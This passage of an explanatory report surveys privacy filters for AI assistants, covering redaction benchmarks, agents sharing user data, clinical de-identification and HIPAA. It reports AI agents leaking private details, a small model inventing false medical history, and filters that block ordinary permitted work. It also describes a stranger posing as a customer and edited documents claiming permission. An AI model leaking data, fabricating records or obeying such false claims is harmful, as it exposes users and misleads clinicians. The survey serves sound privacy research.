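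4. It deletes or generalizes the rest, or asks the user when the answer is unclear.

Dana's assistant would send nearly all of her message to the delivery desk, but it might reduce the forum post to "Has anyone else had a parcel sent to an old address? Mine contained a relative's medicine."

A fixed table can determine what to disclose when the data is already in separate fields. For example, ordinary code can send a courier's system only a name, an address and a phone number. Free text needs a language model to judge what fits the context. An operator can instruct a general model in its prompt or train one on examples. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) includes a prompt for generating such examples, each of which states the user's intention, the sender and the data subject. In its illustration, an assistant books a medical appointment and sends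 the user's medical history to the doctor's office under the usual confidentiality.

### RedactionBench and the limits of agreement

In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested software and people on 200 documents from 11 domains, including medicine, law, finance and email. They based just over half the documents on real sources and filled them with invented details. The documents are much more densely annotated than those in earlier benchmarks, with a median of 108 annotations each.

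The researchers labelled the text by hand in two tiers. Mandatory items, such as a secret access key, are unsafe to share in any setting. Contextual items may need removing, depending on facts outside the document. Everything else is safe text, which a filter should leave alone.

Their measure, the R-Score, divides the number of mandatory items the filter masked, with partial credit for partly masked ones, by the total number of mandatory items plus penalties. Masking safe text adds one to the penalties, or two if the mask fills the whole gap between two items. If a document has four mandatory items and a filter masks three of them and one harmless word, the score is 3 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.60. Contextual items are optional, so masking one completely or leaving it alone doesn't change the score. Masking half of one adds a penalty of 0.5, which would lower the score in the example to 0.55.

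OpenAI's Privacy Filter, the small labelling model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.58. The best model that extracts entities by generating text scored 0.45. Large general-purpose models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 0.71 when they could use file-editing tools. These models did better when the task was presented as editing a file than when they were asked for the personal data.

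These scores are a poor measure of contextual judgement, despite the theory behind the benchmark. In nearly all cases a filter gains nothing by choosing well among the contextual items, and it receives no request, recipient or conversation that would help it choose. The gap between 0.58 and 0.71 mainly shows that large models are better at finding the mandatory items and leaving safe text alone.

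#### What 85 people chose to remove

The user study is more informative about context. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 participants to redact passages from the less structured documents. On average, they redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and 47.7% of the contextual ones, and left 94.1% of the safe stretches alone. Their choices, pooled by majority vote, had an R-Score of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the large models on the same documents. The pooled score was lowest on medical documents, at 0.64. Participants lost points mostly by redacting too much and marking boundaries loosely.

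The study found evidence that the 47.7% redaction rate reflects firm but opposite views rather than shared uncertainty, since some participants redacted almost every contextual item and others almost none. Two participants who saw the same contextual item disagreed about whether to redact it 32.9% of the time, compared with 18.3% for mandatory items. If every contextual item had divided people evenly, they would have disagreed about half the time, so most people must have agreed on some contextual items.

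This means an operator can't satisfy everyone with a fixed rule. Removing all contextual items would overrule 52% of the participants' choices, and keeping them all would overrule 48%. Even a rule that followed the majority on each item would overrule at least a fifth of them, given how often pairs of participants disagreed. A setting that each user could adjust might do better, since much of the difference is between cautious and relaxed people.

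Participants may have disagreed partly because they imagined different readers for the same document. Stating the recipient and purpose could reduce this disagreement, but the study did not test that. The results support a fixed rule for the mandatory items, where nearly nine in ten choices matched the label.

### Redacting to a written policy

An organisation can settle such disagreements by writing down its policy and giving it to the filter. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested this in *RedacBench* with 514 texts written by people: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 government emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 36 student essays. They paired the texts with 187 policies. Some policies are narrow, such as keeping instructors' names confidential, and others cover everything about a company's strategy.

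The researchers then broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, which are single facts that a reader could infer. An email that mentions attending a meeting at a company might yield the proposition that the writer works there. After each redaction, another model judged which propositions a reader could still infer. A good filter removes the facts the policy forbids and keeps the others.

| Method | Forbidden facts removed | Other facts kept |
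|---|---|---|
| Masking words, GPT-5 | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| Masking words, Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 72.8% |
| One rewrite, Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| One rewrite, GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Two rewrites, GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

Among models that only masked words, Qwen3-4B removed the most forbidden facts, but it still left nearly half of them. This supports Brown and colleagues, because the policies are about meanings, and the facts can still be inferred from the words around the mask. Rewriting removed more but destroyed much of the text's value. The most thorough method lost over 60% of the facts it should have kept.

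All the models tested date from 2025, so current ones may score higher. On this material, the judging model missed 1.45% of the facts that were present and marked 2.62% of the absent facts as present. The policies may be easier to apply than real ones, because the researchers derived them from the facts in these same texts.

### Assistants that share data on a user's behalf

An assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and notes must often decide what to disclose. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 such agents on 117 invented tasks. Each task included a set of personal apps, a recipient, details the agent had to include, and details it had to leave out. A typical task was to send a colleague the office-supply entries from a shopping list that also contained personal items.

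On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of the tasks, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. The researchers searched for tasks on which other models had leaked, so these rates are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often assistants leak in daily use. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required details in 96.6% of tasks and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included them in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. An operator that chose an assistant by how often it completes tasks could easily pick one of the worst for privacy.

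Even the most careful agent made mistakes when it had to operate the apps itself. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. It sent all twelve, including errands for the vet, the plumber and the dry cleaner. The request was ambiguous, and asking which items Nora needed would have avoided the problem.

Goel and Gurevych then tried simple remedies on three of the agents. One was to instruct the agents to name the recipient, and the norms appropriate to that recipient, before writing anything. Among the tasks that the agents attempted, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of tasks with all the required details rose from 63.2% to 86.3%.

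They also tried a separate model that redacted each draft without knowing the task. It reduced the share of tasks with leaks from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share with all the required details fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter removed required details along with private ones. The filter was a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6 35B, so a stronger one might have removed fewer required details. But no model could reliably tell from a draft alone that a colleague needs to know about the printer paper and not the birthday present.

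#### Errors that build up

Small error rates matter more when an assistant remembers its user. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, tests this with invented user profiles and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the benchmark labels whether each detail is appropriate to share in each task, so the same detail can be appropriate in one task but not in another.

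*It Takes Two* (2026) used the benchmark to test a small model, Qwen3-4B. After 48 tasks, the model had wrongly revealed about 26% of the private details at least once. An earlier method of training for contextual integrity reduced this to 21%, and the paper's own method kept it below 5%. The exact figures may be hard to check because *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the released dataset has empty labels.

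Training can also make inappropriate disclosures more likely. *Privacy Collapse* found that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may include private details from its memory where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Operators therefore need to repeat their privacy tests after retraining an assistant to be more helpful.

### MemJoin's test of an informed filter

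*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies secrets that no single message contains. In one example, a user asks an assistant to note an appointment date, mentions a booking code in another conversation, and later shows it a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each message is harmless alone, so a filter that scans each message as it arrives has no reason to stop any of them. But if the user then asks for a packing list, the assistant may mention the counselling, the clinic and the date together.

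Their benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases of this kind. The researchers ran each case three times with six memory systems, which store past conversations and retrieve parts of them for later tasks. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers linked the user to the sensitive service, its location and the date. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the answers for every system, and disclosure ranged from 5.9% to 13.9% of cases.

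The researchers then tested several defences. The most successful was an output filter in which a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed each finished answer. The model received the task, the recipient, the purpose, the permitted scope, and the names of the fields that were necessary, prohibited or in dispute, but not the secret itself. It could keep the answer, delete exact stretches of text, or replace the whole answer with a refusal if nothing useful remained. The table gives the results for A-Mem, the memory system with the most disclosures.

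| Defence | Cases with disclosure | Tasks completed | Answers with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 7.2% |
| Privacy instruction to the assistant | 13.2% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| Masking personal details in each stored record | 0% | 5.2% | 26.9% |
| Removing names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| Informed output filter | 0% | 27.8% | 7.9% |

Across all six systems, the output filter cut the number of answers with a complete disclosure from 546 to 5. On A-Mem, masking prevented disclosure just as effectively but left the assistant unable to do most of its work. Like the uninformed filter in Goel and Gurevych's test, the masking model had no information about the task or the recipient.

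The rise in completed tasks is misleading because, for 84 of the 288 tasks, an answer counted as complete only if it left out unrelated personal details. Deleting those details was enough to turn some failures into successes. On the other 204 tasks, average completion across the six systems fell from 13.6% to 12.0%, which could be due to chance, and refusals rose from 10.4% to 13.3%. Masking lowered completion on those tasks much more, to 3.9% or less.

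The filter had advantages that a real one would lack. The researchers supplied an accurate statement of what each recipient was allowed to receive, while an operator would have to write one for every kind of task. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the three judges that scored the answers, although a disclosure counted only if two of them agreed. Because the assistant finished few tasks to begin with, the test can't measure how much the filter would damage a capable assistant's work.

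### The costs of judgement

A contextual filter must read the details it may withhold, so, like a prompted detector, it exposes them to any outside company that runs it. The pharmacy can avoid this by running a model on its own machines, as with local routing, but the models small enough to run cheaply also make more mistakes. Qwen3-4B, for example, is small enough for a laptop but revealed a quarter of the private details in the CIMemories test. Each check also adds a model call and therefore a delay.

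A filter that processes text as it arrives, as in a live conversation or a streamed reply, may also act before it has the context it needs. When Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano redact texts piece by piece, the share of forbidden facts it removed fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because some early sentences became sensitive only in light of later ones.

False context is more dangerous. A stranger could tell the pharmacy's assistant, "I'm Dana, what was in my last order?" The claimed identity and purpose would justify the disclosure if they were true, so a filter that accepts them will reveal the father's medicine to the stranger. The pharmacy should take the recipient's identity from a login or an order record, not from the conversation. The same risk applies to documents that an agent retrieves, because anyone who can edit one could write that the reader has permission to see everything.

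#### The predictability objection

Diamantis argues that contextual integrity, used as a rule for courts, is too open-ended to constrain a powerful party. Judges must weigh values such as freedom, efficiency, security and democracy, which the theory doesn't rank. The outcome also depends on how the setting is described. Nissenbaum compares people who use a search engine to researchers in a library, but Google could call them consumers of its services or an audience for its advertisers, and the norms would change. Diamantis expects companies with money and patience to win such arguments over time. Courts would then treat those companies' practices as part of the normal setting when they judge later cases.

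The objection also applies to software, perhaps with more force, because the operator usually writes the description of the setting and no opponent is there to dispute it. If the pharmacy's marketing team labels its campaign "patient support", a filter that relies on the label may let the diagnosis through. The decision would look reasonable in a log. A customer who complained would have to show that the label was wrong, probably without ever seeing it.

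A language model may also treat two similar messages differently, and its judgements may change when the supplier updates it. An auditor can rerun old messages, but the resulting approvals and refusals do not show how the filter will treat a new one.

Diamantis does not claim that rival theories are better, and he accepts that a narrower list of values would reduce the uncertainty. An operator can do something similar by setting norms in advance that specify the possible recipients, the types of data each may receive, and who can change the norms. The model then only has to decide which type of data a detail is. This is less flexible, and Dana may sometimes have to confirm a disclosure that a sensible person would have made without asking. But an outsider can read the norms and object to them before any data is sent.

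### When a simple rule is better

Brown and colleagues criticize pattern-based removal but accept that it is useful for information that is well defined, unchanging and private regardless of context. Passwords and access keys come closest to this description and are also the best case for blocking. Almost no recipient needs them, so using a model to assess the recipient's purpose adds delay and a chance of error without improving the decision. Pattern matching also makes no exceptions for false claims of authority.

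Simple rules are also easier to test and explain. The pharmacy can run a thousand sample keys through a pattern, count the misses, and expect the same result if it repeats the test. It can also tell a user exactly which rule blocked a message. Simple rules can still be wrong, as when one blocked the test card number, but their errors are easy to find and correct.

Simple rules can also account for context if the operator knows the recipient and keeps the data in labelled fields. For example, the rule "The marketing system may not read prescription records" covers a sender, a recipient and a type of information. Ordinary access controls can enforce it without a language model reading anyone's diagnosis. The pharmacy would still need judgement for free text, where Dana might mention her father's illness in a complaint about a parcel, but it could keep complaints out of the marketing system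 altogether.

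## Effects on medical text and clinical work

Simple rules work badly on clinical notes, where many details that identify a patient are also ones a doctor needs. Most research on the problem concerns de-identification, which means removing identifiers from stored records so researchers can share them. The studies in this section tested software on stored records or invented questions. None measured what happens when a filter blocks or alters a message during a patient's care, so any conclusion about live care is partly inference.

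### Why clinical text is hard

Suppose Dana Whitfield's father goes into hospital and a nurse writes:

> "Martin Whitfield, 78, retired welder, Parkinson's. Hip repaired at AGH 3 March. Confused since 5 March. Daughter says he was clear before the operation."

A filter can remove a patient's name from a clinical note without making the note less useful, but other details are harder to remove without harm. For example, the dates in a note may show that a patient's confusion began two days after surgery, which makes an infection or a painkiller a likelier cause than a slow decline. If the filter replaces both dates with [DATE], a reader can't tell whether the gap was two days or two years. Dates are also very common, and made up 72% of the identifiers in the Houston cancer notes that Palacios and colleagues used to compare detectors.

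Martin's age affects the doses he can tolerate. His old job would matter if he developed a cough, because welding fumes can damage the lungs. His daughter's remark is the only evidence that the confusion is new. In other notes, a relative's illness may point to an inherited disease.

Many fractures and physical signs, like Parkinson's disease, are named after people, and a detector can mistake these eponyms for patients' names. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026), a language model searches German physician letters for identifiers that redaction software missed. Its instructions list the eponyms in each letter so that it won't report them.

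A detector may miss the hospital's initials, "AGH", as the Houston models missed "TCH", or remove a harmless abbreviation that resembles an identifier. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, had a related problem when they searched pregnant women's records for signs of unstable housing, because "RV" could mean "recreational vehicle" or "review".

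### Detectors on referral letters

Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, tested detectors on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists. Some letters were scanned or handwritten, so software first converted them to text. A computer scientist and a physician removed the patients' identifiers by hand, and the team replaced them with invented ones, with some scanning errors added.

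Presidio, Microsoft's free detector, correctly masked 5,508 sensitive tokens across the collection of letters, but it missed 1,772 and wrongly masked 26,544 harmless ones. The average letter had 755 tokens, of which Presidio correctly masked 27, wrongly masked 130 and missed 9. Meta's Llama 3.3, prompted to redact the letters, wrongly masked about 12 tokens per letter and missed only 66 sensitive tokens in the whole collection.

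The researchers ran the same tools on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a large public collection of American hospital records. The summaries came with placeholders, which the researchers filled with invented identifiers.

| Detector | Letters: precision | Letters: recall | Summaries: precision | Summaries: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Presidio, fewer categories | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
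| Deidentify | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

Deidentify is a free tool that combines patterns with trained models. ClinicalBERT is a small model trained on clinical text, including MIMIC-III, which may partly explain its high scores on the summaries. Llama did about equally well on both collections, but it had an advantage on the letters because the researchers had refined its prompt on a tenth of them.

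In the second row, Presidio was limited to selected categories, such as people and phone numbers. This cut its false positives on the summaries from 216,510 to 21,988, while recall fell only from 0.80 to 0.75.

#### Whether clinic details count as identifiers

Aghakasiri and colleagues wanted to keep the names, addresses and phone numbers of doctors and clinics, so they counted masking one as an error. This accounts for much of the low precision on the letters, because referral letters are full of such details and most detectors remove any name they find. Llama's prompt included an instruction to leave providers' information alone.

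The researchers then rescored 100 of the letters, counting clinic details as identifiers. Presidio's precision was 0.38 and ClinicalBERT's was 0.49, both more than double their earlier figures. Llama's precision was 0.63 and its recall 0.81, both lower than before, presumably because it was still following the instruction to keep those details. The comparison is rough because these 100 letters were longer than average. Still, most of what Presidio flagged was not an identifier under either definition, so the choice of definition explains only part of its poor result.

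Neither definition is right for every purpose. A researcher studying arthritis may not need the clinic's phone number, but a rheumatologist with a question about the referral does.

### Medical facts that filters remove

Aghakasiri and colleagues randomly sampled 500 wrong marks from each of three systems on each collection to find out how they affected the letters and summaries. A computer scientist and a physician decided which marks changed clinically relevant information, such as a drug name, a dose or the word "stop" in "stop smoking". Physicians then rated a change as high severity if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

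The last column below multiplies each system's rate by its total number of wrong marks. It counts words, so one lost fact may be counted more than once.

| Records and system | Clinically relevant, of 500 | High severity, of 500 | Relevant words changed per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | about 2 |
| Letters, adapted Deidentify | 22 | 15 | about 4 |
| Letters, ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | about 4 |
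| Summaries, ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | about 4 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | about 13 |
| Summaries, Deidentify | 444 | 387 | about 14 |

On the letters, Llama's errors were the most likely to be clinically relevant, but it made so few that it probably did the least damage overall. The other two systems mostly removed clinic details. The estimates for those two are based on only 22 and 14 cases, so they could easily be off by a third or more.

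In the study's counts, 68% to 87% of clinically relevant false positives caused high-severity changes, compared with 2% to 77% of all false positives. The study's text says that "70-80%" of false positives caused changes that doctors considered serious, but the counts support this only for the clinically relevant ones.

#### Why standard scores miss the damage

Precision and recall count every word equally. Removing "thank" from "thank you for seeing this patient" lowers precision as much as removing "stop" from "stop smoking". Accuracy, the share of words that the detector treats correctly, is even less informative. Presidio's accuracy on the letters was 82%, but a filter that removed nothing would have scored 95%, because only about one word in twenty was sensitive.

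An earlier team had proposed a measure based on ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diseases. A trained model predicts the codes from a note before and after redaction, and the measure is how much the two sets overlap. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that this measure had almost no relationship to the losses people found by comparing the texts by hand. A change to a patient's job, family history or dose can affect treatment without changing any disease code.

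Their own measure uses a language model to check whether any clinical meaning has changed between short matching passages from the two versions. It agreed better with the human reviewers, with correlations of 0.78 on the letters and 0.40 on the summaries, but it is not yet reliable enough to use alone. In one test on summaries redacted by Llama, only 8 of its 72 warnings were correct. A hospital that wants to know what its filter removes therefore still needs clinicians to read a sample.

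### Emergency notes in Bordeaux

A detector trained for one hospital's notes can do much better. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (Dorémus, Russon and colleagues, 2025) uses triage nurses' notes from the adult emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital. The researchers wanted to use the notes for a national study of injuries. Two experts independently marked the identifiers, and a third settled their disagreements.

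Researchers trained three open models on 6,097 notes and tested them on 3,000 others, chosen at random. The best, Mistral 7B, can run on a personal computer with a good graphics card. It found 96.3% of the identifiers, and 97.2% of the items it flagged were identifiers. It wrongly flagged roughly 50 items across all 3,000 notes, while Presidio wrongly flagged 130 in an average referral letter. The notes were short, at about 440 characters, which also helped.

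The model removed every identifier from 872 of the 935 notes that contained any, a whole-note recall of 0.9326, and left at least one in the other 63. For names alone, whole-note recall was 0.9915, with four failures, one involving a patient and three involving doctors. Most failures involved locations. The model left the name of a health or social service facility in 31 notes and a city in 12, and many of the names it missed were abbreviations.

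Dorémus and colleagues checked whether the model had damaged the text using BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences two texts share. The score stayed above 0.986 out of 1, so the model rarely rewrote anything. But BLEU, like precision, would barely drop if the model lost the "no" from "no known allergies."

### Scans and laboratory reports in Oxford

Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, compared nine models on 3,650 records from a group of British hospitals. The records were 1,000 general radiology reports, 1,000 histopathology reports (which describe tissue samples), and 1,650 requests and reports for scans of the shoulder, arm and hand. Two clinicians marked each record.

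| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 0.967 | 0.986 |
| Microsoft Azure's de-identification service | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| AnonCAT, after local training | 0.978 | 0.850 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 0.874 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3 8B with five examples | 0.077 | 0.990 |

The small Llama model found nearly every identifier but wrongly removed about 12 words for every one it removed correctly, including symptoms and diagnoses. Another small model, Google's Gemma 7B, added false medical history and treatment advice to the records. Invented history is more dangerous than a placeholder because a reader has no reason to doubt it. The researchers found no such inventions in the samples they read from the larger models.

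GPT-4's F1 score was 0.949 on the general histopathology reports, which follow a template, and 0.672 on the X-ray reports, which are free text and often mention fractures named after people. Kuo and colleagues suggest that both differences contributed to the gap, but they did not test them separately.

Training on local records can also lower a model's recall for some identifiers. Before this training, AnonCAT caught only 24% of phone numbers because it didn't recognize the hospital's internal extensions. Afterwards it caught 99%, but its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%.

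These results are weak evidence about patients' names, because 6,870 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to staff. Microsoft supplied its service free, and a Microsoft grant paid the $1,000 computing bill, though the company had no say in the design or analysis. The tests date from spring 2024, and newer general models probably do better, judging by the Houston comparison.

Older general models could perform much worse when the instructions were broad. According to *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026), GPT-4o marked 569 items correctly and 4,848 incorrectly. Its instructions were to mask rare diseases and their treatments as well as names and places, so it had to judge what was rare.

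### How many records a block would stop

False alarms matter less when a zero-tolerance filter is applied to medical records than in most settings, because so many of the records contain real identifiers that even a perfect detector would block most of them.

| Records | Containing at least one identifier |
|---|---|
| Referral letters | 204 of 204 |
| Discharge summaries | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| Houston cancer notes | 97 of 100 |
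| Bordeaux triage notes | 935 of 3,000 |

Better software would not prevent these blocks, because the policy requires them. An assistant that summarized referral letters could not summarize any of these 204. The figures don't apply directly to clinicians' typed questions, which are shorter and may not name the patient, but anyone who pastes in part of a record is likely to include a name or a date.

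### Tasks before and after de-identification

A few experiments have run the same medical task on original and altered records. Ralevski and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could find signs of unstable housing in 539 notes about pregnant women from an American hospital group's records. Homelessness raises the risk of complications in pregnancy, and hospitals seldom record it in a form computers can search.

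GPT-4 found 90.6% of the 223 original notes that people had labeled as describing current housing problems. After the hospital's software replaced the identifiers and shifted the dates, GPT-4 found 81.2%, or about 21 fewer notes. In a version that kept the true dates, it found 83.4%, so most of the loss came from changes other than the dates.

The surrogates explain some of the errors. The software sometimes replaced the town or county where a woman lived with the name of a medical facility, and once with a jail, so she appeared to have no home. Shifted dates made some past problems look current. Precision rose slightly, from 83.1% to 86.2%, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4 answering a little differently each time. This variation could also account for part of the fall in recall, but recall fell in every comparison.

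Other tasks show no loss in performance. In the test described earlier, Bao and colleagues found that neither redaction nor surrogates made a real difference to how well small models recognized broad groups of diagnoses. They also cite a 2022 study by Vakili and others, who trained a language model on pseudonymized Swedish clinical text and found no drop on six tasks.

As with the court cases, the task explains much of the difference. Removing where a patient lives takes away direct evidence about housing, but a report of pneumonia still describes pneumonia without the patient's name. Diagnosing a patient from the order in which symptoms appeared would depend more on dates. None of these experiments tested that kind of diagnosis or compared answers to clinicians' questions before and after filtering.

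### What HIPAA asks

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets the main US rules for health information that identifies a patient. It applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle such information for them. It generally doesn't apply when someone types their father's diagnosis into their own chatbot account.

HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets a provider use and share a patient's information for treatment without written permission each time. For example, a nurse can discuss a patient by name with the hospital pharmacist. For many other purposes, such as billing, staff must use or share only the minimum information necessary, but that limit doesn't apply when one provider shares information with another for treatment.

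A software company that handles patient information for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement, which restricts what it may do with the data. According to *ASQ-PHI* (Weatherhead, Golovko and McCaffrey, 2026), hospitals now run language models under such agreements, and clinicians can enter identifiable information into the models. Palacios and colleagues likewise sent notes containing real identifiers to models on Amazon's cloud, under an agreement that the service would neither keep the text nor train on it. A suitable agreement can make it lawful under HIPAA to send health information to an outside model, so Dorémus and colleagues overstate HIPAA's restrictions when they write that doing so breaches both HIPAA and the GDPR.

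De-identification becomes important when information leaves these arrangements, for example in a public dataset or a search on an ordinary website. HIPAA offers two routes:

- **Safe Harbor:** the provider removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, all parts of a date except the year, and ages over 89. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.
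- **Expert determination:** a qualified expert concludes, and documents, that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

The last of the 18 kinds is a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Palacios and colleagues argue that it covers local abbreviations and building names, so a filter that looks only for the other 17 may not be enough. The expert route is more flexible and can let a researcher keep dates if other safeguards make the risk small enough.

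None of these rules requires a zero-tolerance filter. Treatment and vendor agreements allow identifiable information to reach the model, and both de-identification routes allow the rest of the text to be sent once the identifiers are removed. Under Safe Harbor, however, text doesn't qualify if the redactor misses even one name. If a hospital has no agreement with a company, it could reasonably refuse to send that company text it can't confidently clean. That policy is much narrower than blocking every prompt that names a patient.

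### A medication question

Suppose the nurse looking after Martin asks the hospital's assistant:

> "Martin Whitfield, 78, Parkinson's disease, vomiting since his hip operation on 3 March. Can I give him metoclopramide?"

Metoclopramide, a common nausea drug, blocks dopamine, a brain chemical that people with Parkinson's have too little of. It can make their symptoms worse, so doctors generally avoid it for them. A good answer would warn the nurse and tell her to ask the doctor or pharmacist about an alternative.

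| Filter | What the model receives | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Block on first detection | Nothing | No warning |
| Accurate redaction | "[PERSON_1], 78, Parkinson's disease, vomiting since his hip operation on [DATE_1]" | The model can warn her |
| Redaction that takes the disease for a name | "[PERSON_1], 78, [PERSON_2] disease, vomiting since his hip operation on [DATE_1]" | The reason to avoid the drug is gone |
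| Surrogates with the same mistake | "Paul Bennett, 78, Henderson's disease, vomiting since his hip operation on 9 April" | The model may look for the wrong disease |
| No filter, under a vendor agreement | The whole question | The model can warn her |

Blocking is safer here than bad redaction. The nurse can see that she has no answer and can phone the pharmacist, but if redaction removes "Parkinson's" from her question, the model's answer may be that the drug is fine. Blocking is still worse than accurate redaction or an unfiltered model under contract. If she deletes the name and the date but the detector still mistakes "Parkinson's" for a person's name, the filter blocks her again. She might then write "a 78-year-old with a long-term condition", which would get past the filter but leave out the diagnosis needed to check the drug.

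The case for filtering is stronger when the assistant searches the web for recent safety advice. Weatherhead and colleagues call this point the "safe handoff" because the question leaves the system that the hospital's agreement covers. The search needs only "metoclopramide Parkinson's disease", with no name or date.

*ASQ-PHI* (Weatherhead, 2025) describes a test set of 1,051 invented clinical questions, of which 832 contain identifiers and 219 only appear to. Three reviewers checked 300 of the questions and judged 96% clinically plausible. The dataset's page reports that the usual tradeoff between recall and false alarms was severe for Amazon's medical detector.

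Blocking can work at this point if the nurse never sees it. The assistant could write the search query itself, run a detector over it, and write another if the detector finds anything. A false alarm would then delay the search by a second or two, and the nurse's original question, with the diagnosis in it, would stay inside the hospital's system.

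## Effects on customer service and everyday tasks

The effect of a privacy filter on everyday tasks depends on whether the task requires the details it hides. A support agent needs real identifiers to find an order, change an address or verify a caller, but a summary of a complaint about late parcels is just as useful without the customer's name. When people ask a model to translate a letter or edit a resume, they want the names, dates and addresses kept in the result.

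### How often chats contain personal data

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) gives an early estimate of how often chatbot queries contain personal data. It samples WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Microsoft's commercial detector flagged personal data in over 70% of the sampled queries. The share was 48% for translation requests and 16% for code editing.

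Many of those marks were not disclosures. The detector marked names in stories, many of them probably fictional, and mistook fragments of code such as "object.id" for web addresses. The strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were all something else, mostly access tokens that deserved protection anyway. The 70% figure therefore overstates what people reveal. It is a better guide to what a zero-tolerance filter with the same detector would block, because the filter acts on every mark, including the mistaken ones.

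Newer studies use language models to label complete ChatGPT histories donated by users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of individual exchanges among 300 users in the United States and Europe. For email drafting and job searches, more than half of conversations contained personal data. The share of participants who revealed something personal rose from 60% to 70% early in the data to more than 90% later. When people checked a sample, GPT-4o's judgements on personal data were 79% accurate.

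Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analyzed 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of them, mostly about work, education, habits and moods. Of the messages with personal information, 2.0% were classified as personal identifiers and 1.9% as account credentials, together about 1.3% of all messages. The true share must be somewhat higher, because each message counts under only one category, and a resume with a phone number may have been classified as "job and education".

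Even a perfect detector would block about a third of these messages if the operator banned all personal information, and perhaps one or two in a hundred if it banned only identifiers and credentials. False alarms would block more, and they become more likely as the text gets longer.

### Dana's parcel under three designs

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant is an agent that can look up orders and book couriers, and Dana Whitfield sends it her message saying that order 48812 went to her old address.

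If the filter blocks the message, the agent can't start. Dana could instead write "My parcel went to the wrong address", which would pass, but the agent would then have to ask for the order number, and the filter might block her answer. If she has logged in, the pharmacy's software could fetch her recent orders without asking, but a filter that also scans retrieved records would block those too.

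If the filter redacts the order number in a pharmacy customer's message instead of blocking the message, the model can still explain the pharmacy's policy on lost parcels. But it can't look up the order, because the order tool would receive the placeholder [ORDER_1], which matches no order.

A third design restores the real value on the way to the tool. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes it for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to other programs. In its example, an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into a sales database. The client, which is the software that passes data between the model and its tools, replaces names, email addresses and phone numbers with tokens before the model receives them. When the model calls the next tool, the client looks up the tokens and puts the real values back. For Dana, the sequence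 would be:

1. The pharmacy's software replaces her name, order number and old address with placeholders.
2. The model requests a lookup of [ORDER_1].
3. The software substitutes 48812 and runs the lookup.
4. The order record contains Dana's current address, which the software replaces with [ADDRESS_2] before passing the record to the model.
5. The model books a collection from [ADDRESS_1] and a delivery to [ADDRESS_2], and the courier's system receives both real addresses.

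| Design | Result for Dana | Data the model company receives | Data the tools receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A notice, and no help with the parcel | None | None |
| Redaction alone | General advice | The remark about the only vet, and her father's illness | [ORDER_1], which matches nothing |
| Restoration in tool calls | The agent finds the parcel and sends a courier | The same two details, plus anything the detector misses in the order record | The real order number and both addresses |

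The order system already holds Dana's details and the courier needs the addresses, so restoring the details exposes little that the task doesn't require. But it hides no more from the model company than ordinary redaction does. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) likewise found that a message-writing agent given a placeholder instead of a name still disclosed what the person had done.

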